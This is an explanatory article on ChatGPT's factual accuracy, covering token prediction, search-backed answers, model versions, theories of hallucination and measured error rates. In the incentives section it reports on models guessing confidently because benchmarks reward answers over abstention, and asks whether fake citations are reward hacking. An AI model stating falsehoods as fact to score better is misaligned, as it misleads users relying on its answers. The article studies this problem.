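# ChatGPT as a source of factual answers: hallucination, misattributed sources and errors on contested subjects

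## How ChatGPT answers a factual question and the ways it can be wrong

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. A user asks a question in ordinary language, on almost any subject, and gets a written answer within seconds. By August 2026 a billion people were using it every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and many now ask it questions they once took to an encyclopedia or a search engine.

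ChatGPT's answers read equally well whether they are right or wrong. An answer may give a false date, or it may get every fact right but cite a journal article that doesn't exist or link to a real page about something else.

### One word at a time

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which predicts what comes next in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's guesses are close to random. Training adjusts its weights, the many numbers that determine its predictions, in small steps over millions of sentences, until "right", "around" and "back" come out as likely continuations and "purple" does not.

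This stage is called pre-training. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats it as a good place to start but warns that the full story is more complex. For one thing, OpenAI follows it with post-training, which makes the model follow instructions in a conversation instead of merely continuing the text it receives.

When a question arrives, the system splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and the model starts again on the slightly longer text. In symbols, the probability of a whole answer $w_1,\dots,w_n$ to a question $q$ is

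$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid q,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

ChatGPT generates each token with a probability that depends on the question and all the tokens before it. None of these probabilities is a separate test of whether the finished sentence is true.

The model also picks words partly by chance. In an invented example, the next word in an answer should be a month, and the model gives February a probability of 0.7, March 0.2 and all other continuations 0.1. If February is right, about three in ten attempts will go wrong at this point, in sentences worded as confidently as the correct ones. OpenAI says this randomness is why the same question can get different answers.

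The model does not look up answers in its training texts. According to OpenAI, it keeps no copies of them, only weights. That is probably a slight simplification, since OpenAI also says it removes duplicate content from the training data to reduce the risk of the model repeating it, and that risk exists only if the model can sometimes reproduce passages. But for an ordinary fact, there is no stored page that the model could check or that a user could ask to see.

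*A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) reproduces an early exchange in which a user asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. ChatGPT said no, but the densities it then gave, about 1.33 grams per cubic centimeter for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn, make the answer yes. It added that Saturn is less than half as dense as Jupiter, which is slightly wrong by the same figures (0.69 is 52% of 1.33). When the user pointed out the contradiction, ChatGPT apologized and withdrew the nearly correct statement about Saturn, but left its wrong answer to the original question uncorrected.

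In that exchange, ChatGPT gave its verdict before the numbers that refuted it. Reasoning models such as o3, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in April 2025, still predict text token by token, but they work through a problem before starting the visible answer, so they may correct an early mistake before the user sees it.

### Memory-only and search-backed answers

Everything so far describes a memory-only answer, which the model produces from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. ("Memory" here does not refer to the ChatGPT feature of that name, which keeps details about the user from one chat to the next.) A search-backed answer is one that ChatGPT writes after searching the web and reading pages.

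When ChatGPT answers from memory, it has no information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* put the cutoff of GPT-5.2 at August 2025. The model came out in December 2025 and stayed in ChatGPT until June 2026, by which time its knowledge was about ten months out of date unless it searched.

When ChatGPT searches the web to answer a question, it first rewrites the question as a search query. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search company the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after going through the results, the narrower query "CHS-114 conference 2025". It then reads the pages it can open, which exclude some behind paywalls and some whose owners have blocked it.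 The text it finds is added to the question as input for the model, which writes the answer one token at a time, as it does without search, usually with links.

Search gives the model better text to continue but doesn't change how it writes. A search-backed answer can be wrong because the query didn't fit the question, the page was bad, or the answer departed from a good page. In August 2026 OpenAI still listed better use of the sources the model finds among its improvements, which suggests that finding a source and using it properly are separate problems.

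ChatGPT gained web access in stages. OpenAI gave a first group of users a browsing plugin in March 2023 and extended browsing to paying subscribers as a beta feature in May. In July the company switched it off because ChatGPT could print the full text of a web page on request. Browsing came back in late September 2023 and left beta in October, still for paying customers. OpenAI added a dedicated search feature in late 2024. *Introducing ChatGPT search* describes it as a specially trained version of GPT-4o that uses outside search companies and material from partner publishers. Since June 2025 it has been able to run several searches by itself for a complicated question.

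Search tools are on by default for all models, according to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, but ChatGPT decides case by case whether to use them. Links are more likely when a question depends on recent or changing information, or when the user asks for sources, according to OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*. ChatGPT may well answer from memory when asked about a medieval king. Users can also turn on web search themselves by using an icon mentioned in OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT FAQ*.

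OpenAI advises users to check whether ChatGPT searched the web by looking for web sources in the response. This works for links that open. A reference in the text without a working link is much weaker evidence, because a model can write a plausible citation from memory. GPT-6 has made it harder to tell which parts of an answer came from a search. Since October 2026, ChatGPT can begin its answer while it is still using tools and add findings as they come in, so the opening lines may be based on memory and the rest on web pages.

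### Which ChatGPT?

A test result for "ChatGPT" means little without a date, since OpenAI has replaced the model behind the name many times. These are the main changes up to the end of October 2026:

| Date | Model | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Everyone, at launch |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Paying subscribers |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Free and paying users |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Default for all logged-in users |
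| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Free and paying users |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Default for all users |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Luna version for free users, updated Sol version for paying users |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 | Luna version for free users, Sol version for most paying users |

The date of a ChatGPT answer may not be enough to identify the model that produced it. In April 2023, a subscriber could be using GPT-4 while a free user was on GPT-3.5. OpenAI also updates models without renaming them, as it did with GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and again in June. For a while in 2026, ChatGPT switched users who reached their usage limit to a smaller fallback model that did not appear in the menu.

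OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available through the API, a separate service for programmers. Readers could therefore mistake a later study of GPT-4o through the API for a test of ChatGPT, though ChatGPT users could no longer choose that model.

### Five answers to one question

"When did OpenAI retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT?" is a convenient test question because the release notes give the date. The five answers below are invented examples, not ChatGPT output.

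1. Correct: "OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026."
2. Hallucinated: "OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025."
3. Partly true: "GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025."
4. Correct, with a fabricated reference: "OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Halvorsen and Pike's article 'Sunset Schedules for Chatbots' in the *Journal of Model Lifecycles*."
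5. Correct, with a real source that does not support it: "OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as Borji reports in *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures*."

The April date is false because it belongs to GPT-4, a different model with nearly the same name, which OpenAI retired on 30 April 2025. Whether this is a hallucination depends on the definition. In the narrow sense, a model hallucinates only when it makes something up, while in the wide sense any factual error counts. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* uses wording closer to the narrow sense when it warns that ChatGPT will occasionally "make up facts". Borji noted in 2023 that people often used the word for chatbots' factual errors in general, and OpenAI now applies it to wrong dates, invented studies and even overconfident answers to ambiguous questions.

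From here on, hallucination means a false statement that a model presents as fact, whether the model invented it or mixed it up with something real. This is close to the wide sense but leaves out overconfidence. The definition is practical because a tester can establish that a date is wrong but usually can't tell where it came from.

The sentence about GPT-5 contains no false statement, but it would lead someone who asked when GPT-4o was retired to believe it happened in August 2025. Paying users got GPT-4o back within days and kept it for another six months. Such an answer is a partial truth, meaning that its statements are only partly correct, or are all correct but misleading because something necessary is missing, outdated or too general. An example of a partly correct answer is "OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT and the API on 13 February 2026". The date is correct for ChatGPT, but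 the part about the API is a hallucination.

The two answers with bad sources repeat the correct answer word for word, but their attribution, the naming of a source to support a statement, is wrong. Halvorsen and Pike's article is a fabricated reference, a citation to a work, page or case that does not exist, and a search for the title would expose it. The citation of Borji is a misattribution, which means crediting a real source with something it does not say, or crediting the wrong source. A search would find Borji's paper, so a reader would have to open it to catch the error, or at least notice that Borji finished it in April 2023, a year before GPT-4o came out.

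The reverse also happens, when an answer attributes a false statement to a real source. One example is "OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 30 April 2025, according to its release notes." The notes give that date for GPT-4, so a hurried reader who opens them may miss the error. An answer can also be wrong because it accurately repeats a source's mistake. LIMSWiki's *ChatGPT*, an article on a wiki about laboratory software, lists GPT-6 Astra as the chatbot's engine. An answer that repeated this in late October 2026, with a link, would have cited the article accurately but misled free users, who were getting GPT-6 Luna.

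A model can also decline to answer or reply that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention. That would have been the best reply for GPT-5.2 without search when asked about GPT-4o's retirement in March 2026. Testers have to decide how to score abstention, because a model that abstains often will make fewer false statements but will also be less useful.

ChatGPT's error rate can be measured at the claim level, as the share of individual factual statements that are wrong, or at the response level, as the share of whole answers that contain at least one wrong statement. The two rates can differ widely for the same answers. If each answer makes ten statements, and each statement independently has a 5% chance of being false, the claim-level rate is 5% and the response-level rate is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Real errors tend to cluster, which narrows the gap somewhat, but a figure for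 ChatGPT's accuracy still means little unless the reader knows which rate it is based on.

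## Hallucination: why a language model states things that are false

In May 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and three co-authors asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o and without searching the web, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and the year was 2001. ChatGPT got the university and field right, and the title it gave was plausible.

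In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce a widely discussed explanation. They argue that pre-training produces false statements even when the training texts contain none, because writing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether text is valid. The errors mainly concern facts that the texts rarely repeat. Later training fails to remove these errors because the tests on which developers compete reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

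### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The first step turns a language model into a quiz-taker. Half of the statements in the quiz are true and come from the kind of text the model learned from. The other half are false, picked at random from the set $\mathcal{E}$ of all plausible false statements. The quiz-taker accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

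$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err$_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of quiz items it gets wrong, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of real text.

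To see why this holds, suppose the quiz-taker accepts a false statement. The model must then generate that statement with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is over twice the statement's share of the quiz, hence the factor of 2. Now suppose the quiz-taker rejects true statements. If those make up 30% of real text, a model that matches real text must also put about 30% of its output below the threshold. Most of that output must be false, because there are few true statements and the model gives each of the rejected ones a tiny probability.

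For example, suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training texts. Of the 365 possible statements about it, one is true and 364 are false. The model has no information about the date, so it gives each one a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the quiz-taker rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half of the quiz wrong. Since it accepted nothing, $\delta$ is zero, and the bound is $2\times\tfrac12-\tfrac1{364}$, or 99.7%. A model that names dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

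The proof applies to any system that learns to imitate a body of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time or uses ChatGPT's network design. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares the problem to sorting photos of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out an animal's birthday from a photo.

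### Facts that the training texts mention once

Nobody can list everything a model has never read, so to estimate how many facts are like that birthday, Kalai and colleagues adapt a method from Alan Turing. It uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. For example, if a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

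For a language model, the singleton rate sr is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. For arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts, the theorem gives with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\delta-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}-\frac{2}{W}$$

where $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. Kalai and colleagues summarize this as a rule: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pre-training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The rule leaves out the correction terms. With 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound is about 18%, less $\delta$. With one million examples it is under 8%. So the 20% floor is really a statement about very large training sets, which ChatGPT's models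 do have.

The number of birthdays the model saw only once indicates how many others it never saw. The once-seen birthdays are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have learned some of them.

The pattern fits some of what people see when they use chatbots. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the texts repeat capitals constantly, and they do badly on details that appear in a single obituary or in the minutes of a town meeting. But the pattern doesn't explain why models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles. Other texts usually mention a published work many times, so the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to a "poor model", meaning that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. They give the same explanation for DeepSeek-V3, which counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because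 it reads text in tokens, not letters. This explanation may well be right, but it is much less precise than the theorem and could apply to almost any error.

The theorem is also hard to test on a real model. The 2026 paper reports that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the link between singletons and hallucination. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the weakest condition under which an earlier version of the framework implies hallucination, notes that researchers can only estimate the unseen share and the mismatch indirectly. The bound therefore explains which facts are at risk, but it doesn't give an error rate for ChatGPT.

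### Why guessing pays

Developers use post-training partly to make their models state fewer falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues blame the guessing that survives on how developers measure progress.

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability $p$ of being right. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Answering then earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so answering always pays. Even a random birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. If a wrong answer instead costs $t/(1-t)$ points, answering pays only when

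$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, when } p>t$$

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9, it is 90%. (The 2025 preprint misprints the 3 as a 2.) Guessing a birthday at random with a one-point penalty loses 363/365 of a point on average.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table below adds each model's score per 100 questions, with and without a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. OpenAI doesn't say in its summary whether the models could search the web, but error rates this high suggest that they answered from memory.

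| Model | Abstains | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini under the usual scoring, but 47 points lower with the penalty. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking, because o4-mini gave only two more right answers per hundred questions and 49 more wrong ones. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, and with the penalty it would score lower than a program that replied "I don't know" to everything.

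Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, the grading model could well give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 and an answer containing factual errors a 5 or 6.

The step from test scores to behavior is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The 2026 paper argues that developers use the scores to choose data, designs and training methods, and so end up optimizing for them. Vempala, a co-author, claims more directly in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training itself penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

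A different incentive may also contribute to hallucination. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) presents an economic model of systems that earn a reward when an evaluator prefers their answer to a rival's. In the model's basic version, made-up answers have exactly the same overall distribution as true ones, so the two groups can't be told apart by their distributions. Giving credit for abstention on benchmarks would not remove this incentive.

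*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but never separate the two in an experiment. Their SimpleQA example can't separate them because the two models differ in more than their training incentives. The example does show that a developer can act before the leaderboards change, since OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of the questions and scored two points lower as a result.

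### Familiar names and late warnings

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can make hallucination worse. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on facts that were new to it first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), a review for ordinary users, also lists new knowledge in fine-tuning as a cause of hallucination. A plausible reason is that such examples train the model to produce answers that its earlier training gave it no basis for, and that it then does the same with questions it was never taught to answer.

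Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, suggests one reason a model answers when it should decline. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes Anthropic's research on its own model, Claude, which declined to answer unfamiliar questions by default. Circuits that respond to "known entities" switched this default off, sometimes wrongly. A reader's review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the examples of the basketball player Michael Jordan and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy's name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact it needs to answer.

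That would fit the dissertation example fairly well, because Kalai's name is much more common in the machine learning literature than the title of his thesis. But the evidence comes from Claude, and GPT-4o may work differently.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Just before each model produced its first token, they compared its highest score for a token that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". Which score was higher matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. On unanswerable questions the scores shifted toward abstention, but the models still leaned toward answering 27% of these questions on average, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

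Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. The components that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A small add-on program trained on the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than a method based on the model's own scores.

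So at least some hallucinations occur even though the network contains a usable warning signal. How many is unclear, because the study used questions that have no definite answer or lack the information needed to answer them. Getting the title of a real dissertation wrong is a different problem, and the network may contain no warning signal in that case.

### What the bounds assume

The theorems apply to base models, which have had only pre-training, and ChatGPT has never run on one. Pre-training keeps the mismatch $\delta$ small because a model that systematically departs from its training texts predicts them less well. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities tracked how often it was right after pre-training alone, but did so less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Kalai and colleagues see departing from the training texts as the way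 to avoid hallucination. A model that declines to give birthdays it doesn't know no longer imitates texts full of birthdays, so $\delta$ becomes large and the floor on the error rate disappears.

The first bound is also useful only when there are many more false answers than valid ones. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the term $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is at least 1 and the bound drops to about zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

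The singleton bound also assumes that one fact gives no clue to another, but real facts usually do. For example, a model that has learned when a newspaper printed an obituary can narrow down the date of death to a few days. Two other assumptions, that the training texts contain no errors and that each fact can be stated in only one way, make the bound too generous to the model. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger. Vempala said at the talk that the work was "entirely theoretical".

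### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the view that incentives explain hallucination. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, continues patterns in text and has no contact with the world the text describes. Where the training data are thin, it fills the gap with text that fits the pattern. It cannot detect that it has done this, and it has no mechanism for withholding an answer. On this view, even "I don't know" is just another learned phrase. Their evidence is the "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks a model's claims against a structured body of facts and makes the model abstain when a claim fails. In their tests, this prevented all false answers.

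Part of this criticism is mistaken, because the first half of the 2025 paper derives errors from pre-training itself, without mentioning incentives. The claim that a transformer cannot hold back an answer is also hard to reconcile with Claude's default refusal, or with a GPT-5 model that declined half of the SimpleQA questions. "I don't know" may be a learned phrase, but it helps the user if it tends to appear where the answer would have been wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing when they say that a model cannot check its weights against the world. The Oracle can make that check only for facts in its database. Kalai and colleagues use a similar device to argue the opposite case. They describe a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else, which would never hallucinate but which nobody would want to use in place of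 ChatGPT.

Other critics rely on mathematical proofs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) summarizes several. Some use the theory of computation to prove that no computable model can learn every true function or verify every truth. Another proves that pushing hallucination below a certain level drastically narrows the range of what a model can produce. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. That is a fair answer to the proofs about computation, which rule out a model that answers every question correctly but not one that leaves some unanswered. It is a weaker answer to the proof about range, because a model that often declines to answer also produces a narrower range of output.

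Yona and colleagues think a model must give up many right answers to get rid of the wrong ones. They distinguish calibration, which means that answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave every answer with 60% confidence, and was right on 60% of them, would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, because its confidence would not indicate which answers were wrong.

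A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance. According to Yona and colleagues, published results for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% at an AUROC of 0.71 meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only above 0.95. They also cite research in which models learned to "confess" to deliberate violations but not to hallucinations, which is expected if the models have no internal sign of the error.

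In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison on GPT-5-mini, through an API with default settings, which allows a rough check on a real model. Given the bare questions, the model was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and declined the rest. When told that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, it answered nearly everything and was right on 21.8% and wrong on 76.7%. Without that instruction, then, it gave about a quarter fewer right answers and nearly three quarters fewer wrong ones, though it still answered a fifth of all questions wrongly. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers it gave when told to guess added to its correct total. The model thus separated right answers from wrong ones better than the simulation might suggest, although SimpleQA is so hard for it that most of its guesses are wrong.

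Yona and colleagues would prefer models to hedge doubtful answers. An answer such as "possibly 2001, but I'm not sure" keeps the information without presenting it as fact, so it would not count as a hallucination as defined here. The hedge has to reflect how likely the model is to give a different answer if asked again. A model that hedged everything would be no help. Hedging this way can't catch errors that a model repeats consistently. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and would address them by giving models more knowledge.

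### Changing the scoring

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when errors are costly. They call this an open rubric. In the same February 2026 experiments they tried it on four leading models, including GPT-5, together with a simple safeguard: the model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. These are GPT-5's average scores per question:

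| Scoring | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, rule not stated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| One-point penalty, rule not stated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| No penalty, rule stated | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| One-point penalty, rule stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The first row shows the incentive problem, since a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject a safeguard that prevents many errors. When the question includes the rule, the safeguard helps with or without a penalty. Without a penalty, the model uses its second look to pick the better answer instead of abstaining. The other three models showed the same pattern.

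Telling GPT-5 about the one-point penalty raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18 without retraining, but it still guessed too much. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

These results support the claim that current scoring discourages caution. They don't test the larger claim that models would hallucinate less if developers trained and selected them under the new rules. *I-CALM* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged and offers it incentives to abstain, though it lists other research that builds rewards for abstention into training. Another difficulty is that ChatGPT's users rarely say how sure they want it to be. Someone who asks for a date of birth may be solving a crossword or filling in a legal form, and the two call for different confidence thresholds.

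### Whether search solves the problem

Web search can supply facts that a model did not learn in training. A birthday that appeared once in the training data, or never, may be easy to find online. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations but deny that it eliminates them. Some birthdays are not on any web page, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Search also does little to prevent miscalculations, such as miscounting the Ds in a word.

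Yona and colleagues add that a model needs some measure of its own uncertainty to determine when to search and how much weight to give a page that contradicts what it learned in training. ChatGPT decides case by case whether to search. If a familiar name can trigger a confident answer when the model lacks the facts, the same false confidence may keep ChatGPT from looking them up.

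## How often ChatGPT's factual claims are wrong

ChatGPT's error rate depends on the test and on whether the model can search the web. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before it answers, 0.8% of individual claims were wrong and about 6% of answers contained an error when the model could search. Without search, 11% to 12% of answers contained an error. On a benchmark of short, difficult questions, an OpenAI model released four months before GPT-5.2 got 40% wrong without search.

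These figures come from different kinds of test, so they don't contradict each other. Short-answer benchmarks, such as SimpleQA, its revised version SimpleQA Verified, and AA-Omniscience, use questions with one right answer each. They are easy to score, but few people use ChatGPT to answer quiz questions. In its own tests, OpenAI mostly gives the model realistic prompts, lets it answer at length, and has a second model check every claim. This is closer to ordinary use, but the second model also makes mistakes.

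### Short questions with one right answer

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety and reliability, contains SimpleQA results for models without web access. In the table below, the last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
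| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |

In August 2025, ChatGPT used the fast model gpt-5-main for most questions and gpt-5-thinking for the harder ones. The nano model was a very small version for programmers.

OpenAI uses the term "hallucination rate" for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. By that measure the nano model was the best of the five, although it answered only 11% of the questions correctly. A user who has received an answer needs to know the share of given answers that are wrong. That was 74% for the nano model and 42% for gpt-5-thinking, so the ranking reverses. The last column measures how a model behaves when it doesn't have the right answer. The large models did badly here because they almost always guessed, which the scoring of most benchmarks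 encourages.

### Checking every claim in a realistic answer

For its main test of GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of the results from August 2025, gives these values for models that could also search the web:

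| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The default model was much less reliable than the one OpenAI could advertise. About one in nine of gpt-5-main's answers contained a major error, compared with one in 21 for gpt-5-thinking. Both improved on the models they replaced, GPT-4o and o3, which made major errors in more than a fifth of their answers, even with search.

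The improvement varied by test. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, wrong claims fell by 65% on the ChatGPT prompts, but wrong answers on SimpleQA fell only from 46% to 40%. OpenAI also used two public sets of prompts that require long answers. LongFact covers details about people, places or broad concepts, and FActScore covers biographies of notable people. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing.

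A likely reason is that a short question requires one specific fact, whether or not the model has learned it, while a biography can leave out doubtful facts. ChatGPT's overview of a person's life may therefore be more accurate than its answer to a question about that person's second employer.

For the LongFact and FActScore tests, OpenAI had o3 list all relevant claims in an answer and divide them into batches of ten. A fresh instance of o3 then received each batch with the question and the full answer, searched the web, and marked every claim as true, false or unsure. o3 therefore graded its own answers as well as its successor's. Any bias toward its own answers would have made the successor's gain look smaller, so the gain is probably real.

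OpenAI tested the grader for the ChatGPT prompts by having people judge extracted claims. The people agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors the people had missed.

People and the grader disagreed on one claim in four, which is a lot for a tool meant to detect error rates of a few percent. The sample probably contained an unusually large share of disputed claims, because people and a grader would rarely disagree that often about ordinary answers, in which most claims are plainly true. But false alarms matter more as models improve. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.5% of true claims would hardly affect o3's measured error rate of 12.7%, but would account for more than half of a measured rate of 0.8%. Comparisons between models scored by the same grader are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

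### From wrong claims to flawed answers

If errors are independent, an answer with $n$ claims, each wrong with probability $e$, has a $1-(1-e)^n$ chance of containing at least one error, as in the earlier example with ten statements. The August 2025 chart implies that gpt-5-thinking makes about 7.5 claims per answer, of which 7.2 are correct. The news site aigazine, citing OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) for GPT-5.2, reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its answers contained a major error. With $e=0.008$ and $n=7.5$, the formula also gives 5.8%. It gives 5.5% for seven claims and 6.2% for eight.

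OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), supports the response-level figure. It lists 93.9% of the model's answers with search as error-free, so 6.1% had errors. For the previous model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, released in November 2025, the page's figures give an error rate of 8.8%, the same as aigazine reports. The small difference from aigazine's figure for GPT-5.2 may come from different settings.

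But the formula matches the 5.8% partly by luck. OpenAI's claim-level rate counts every factual error, while its response-level rate counts only answers with a major error. The estimate of 7.5 claims also comes from a different model in an earlier test.

Clustered errors would make the match even harder to explain. One hundred answers with 7.5 claims each contain 750 claims, of which 0.8%, or six, are wrong. If each error falls in a different answer, 6% of the answers are flawed, but that drops to 3% if the errors come in pairs. A single answer could contain all six if ChatGPT confuses two people with the same name and gets everything about one of them wrong.

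If answers contained an average of 7.5 claims, a major-error rate of 5.8% would require nearly every wrong claim to be a major error in a separate answer. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained more claims than that on average. With 15 claims per answer, 100 answers would contain 12 wrong claims, enough for about six answers to have a major error even if some wrong claims were minor or occurred in the same answer.

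In the August 2025 figures, by contrast, gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.5 claims per answer with a 4.5% error rate. The formula predicts that 29% of its answers would contain an error of some kind, but only 4.8% contained a major one. For o3, the formula predicts 70%, and 22% of answers contained a major error. Either most of the errors were minor or they were concentrated in a few answers, and these figures don't show which. Multiplying the claim-level error rate by the average number of claims per answer gives an upper limit on the share of answers with errors. The true share may be several times lower, especially if only serious errors count.

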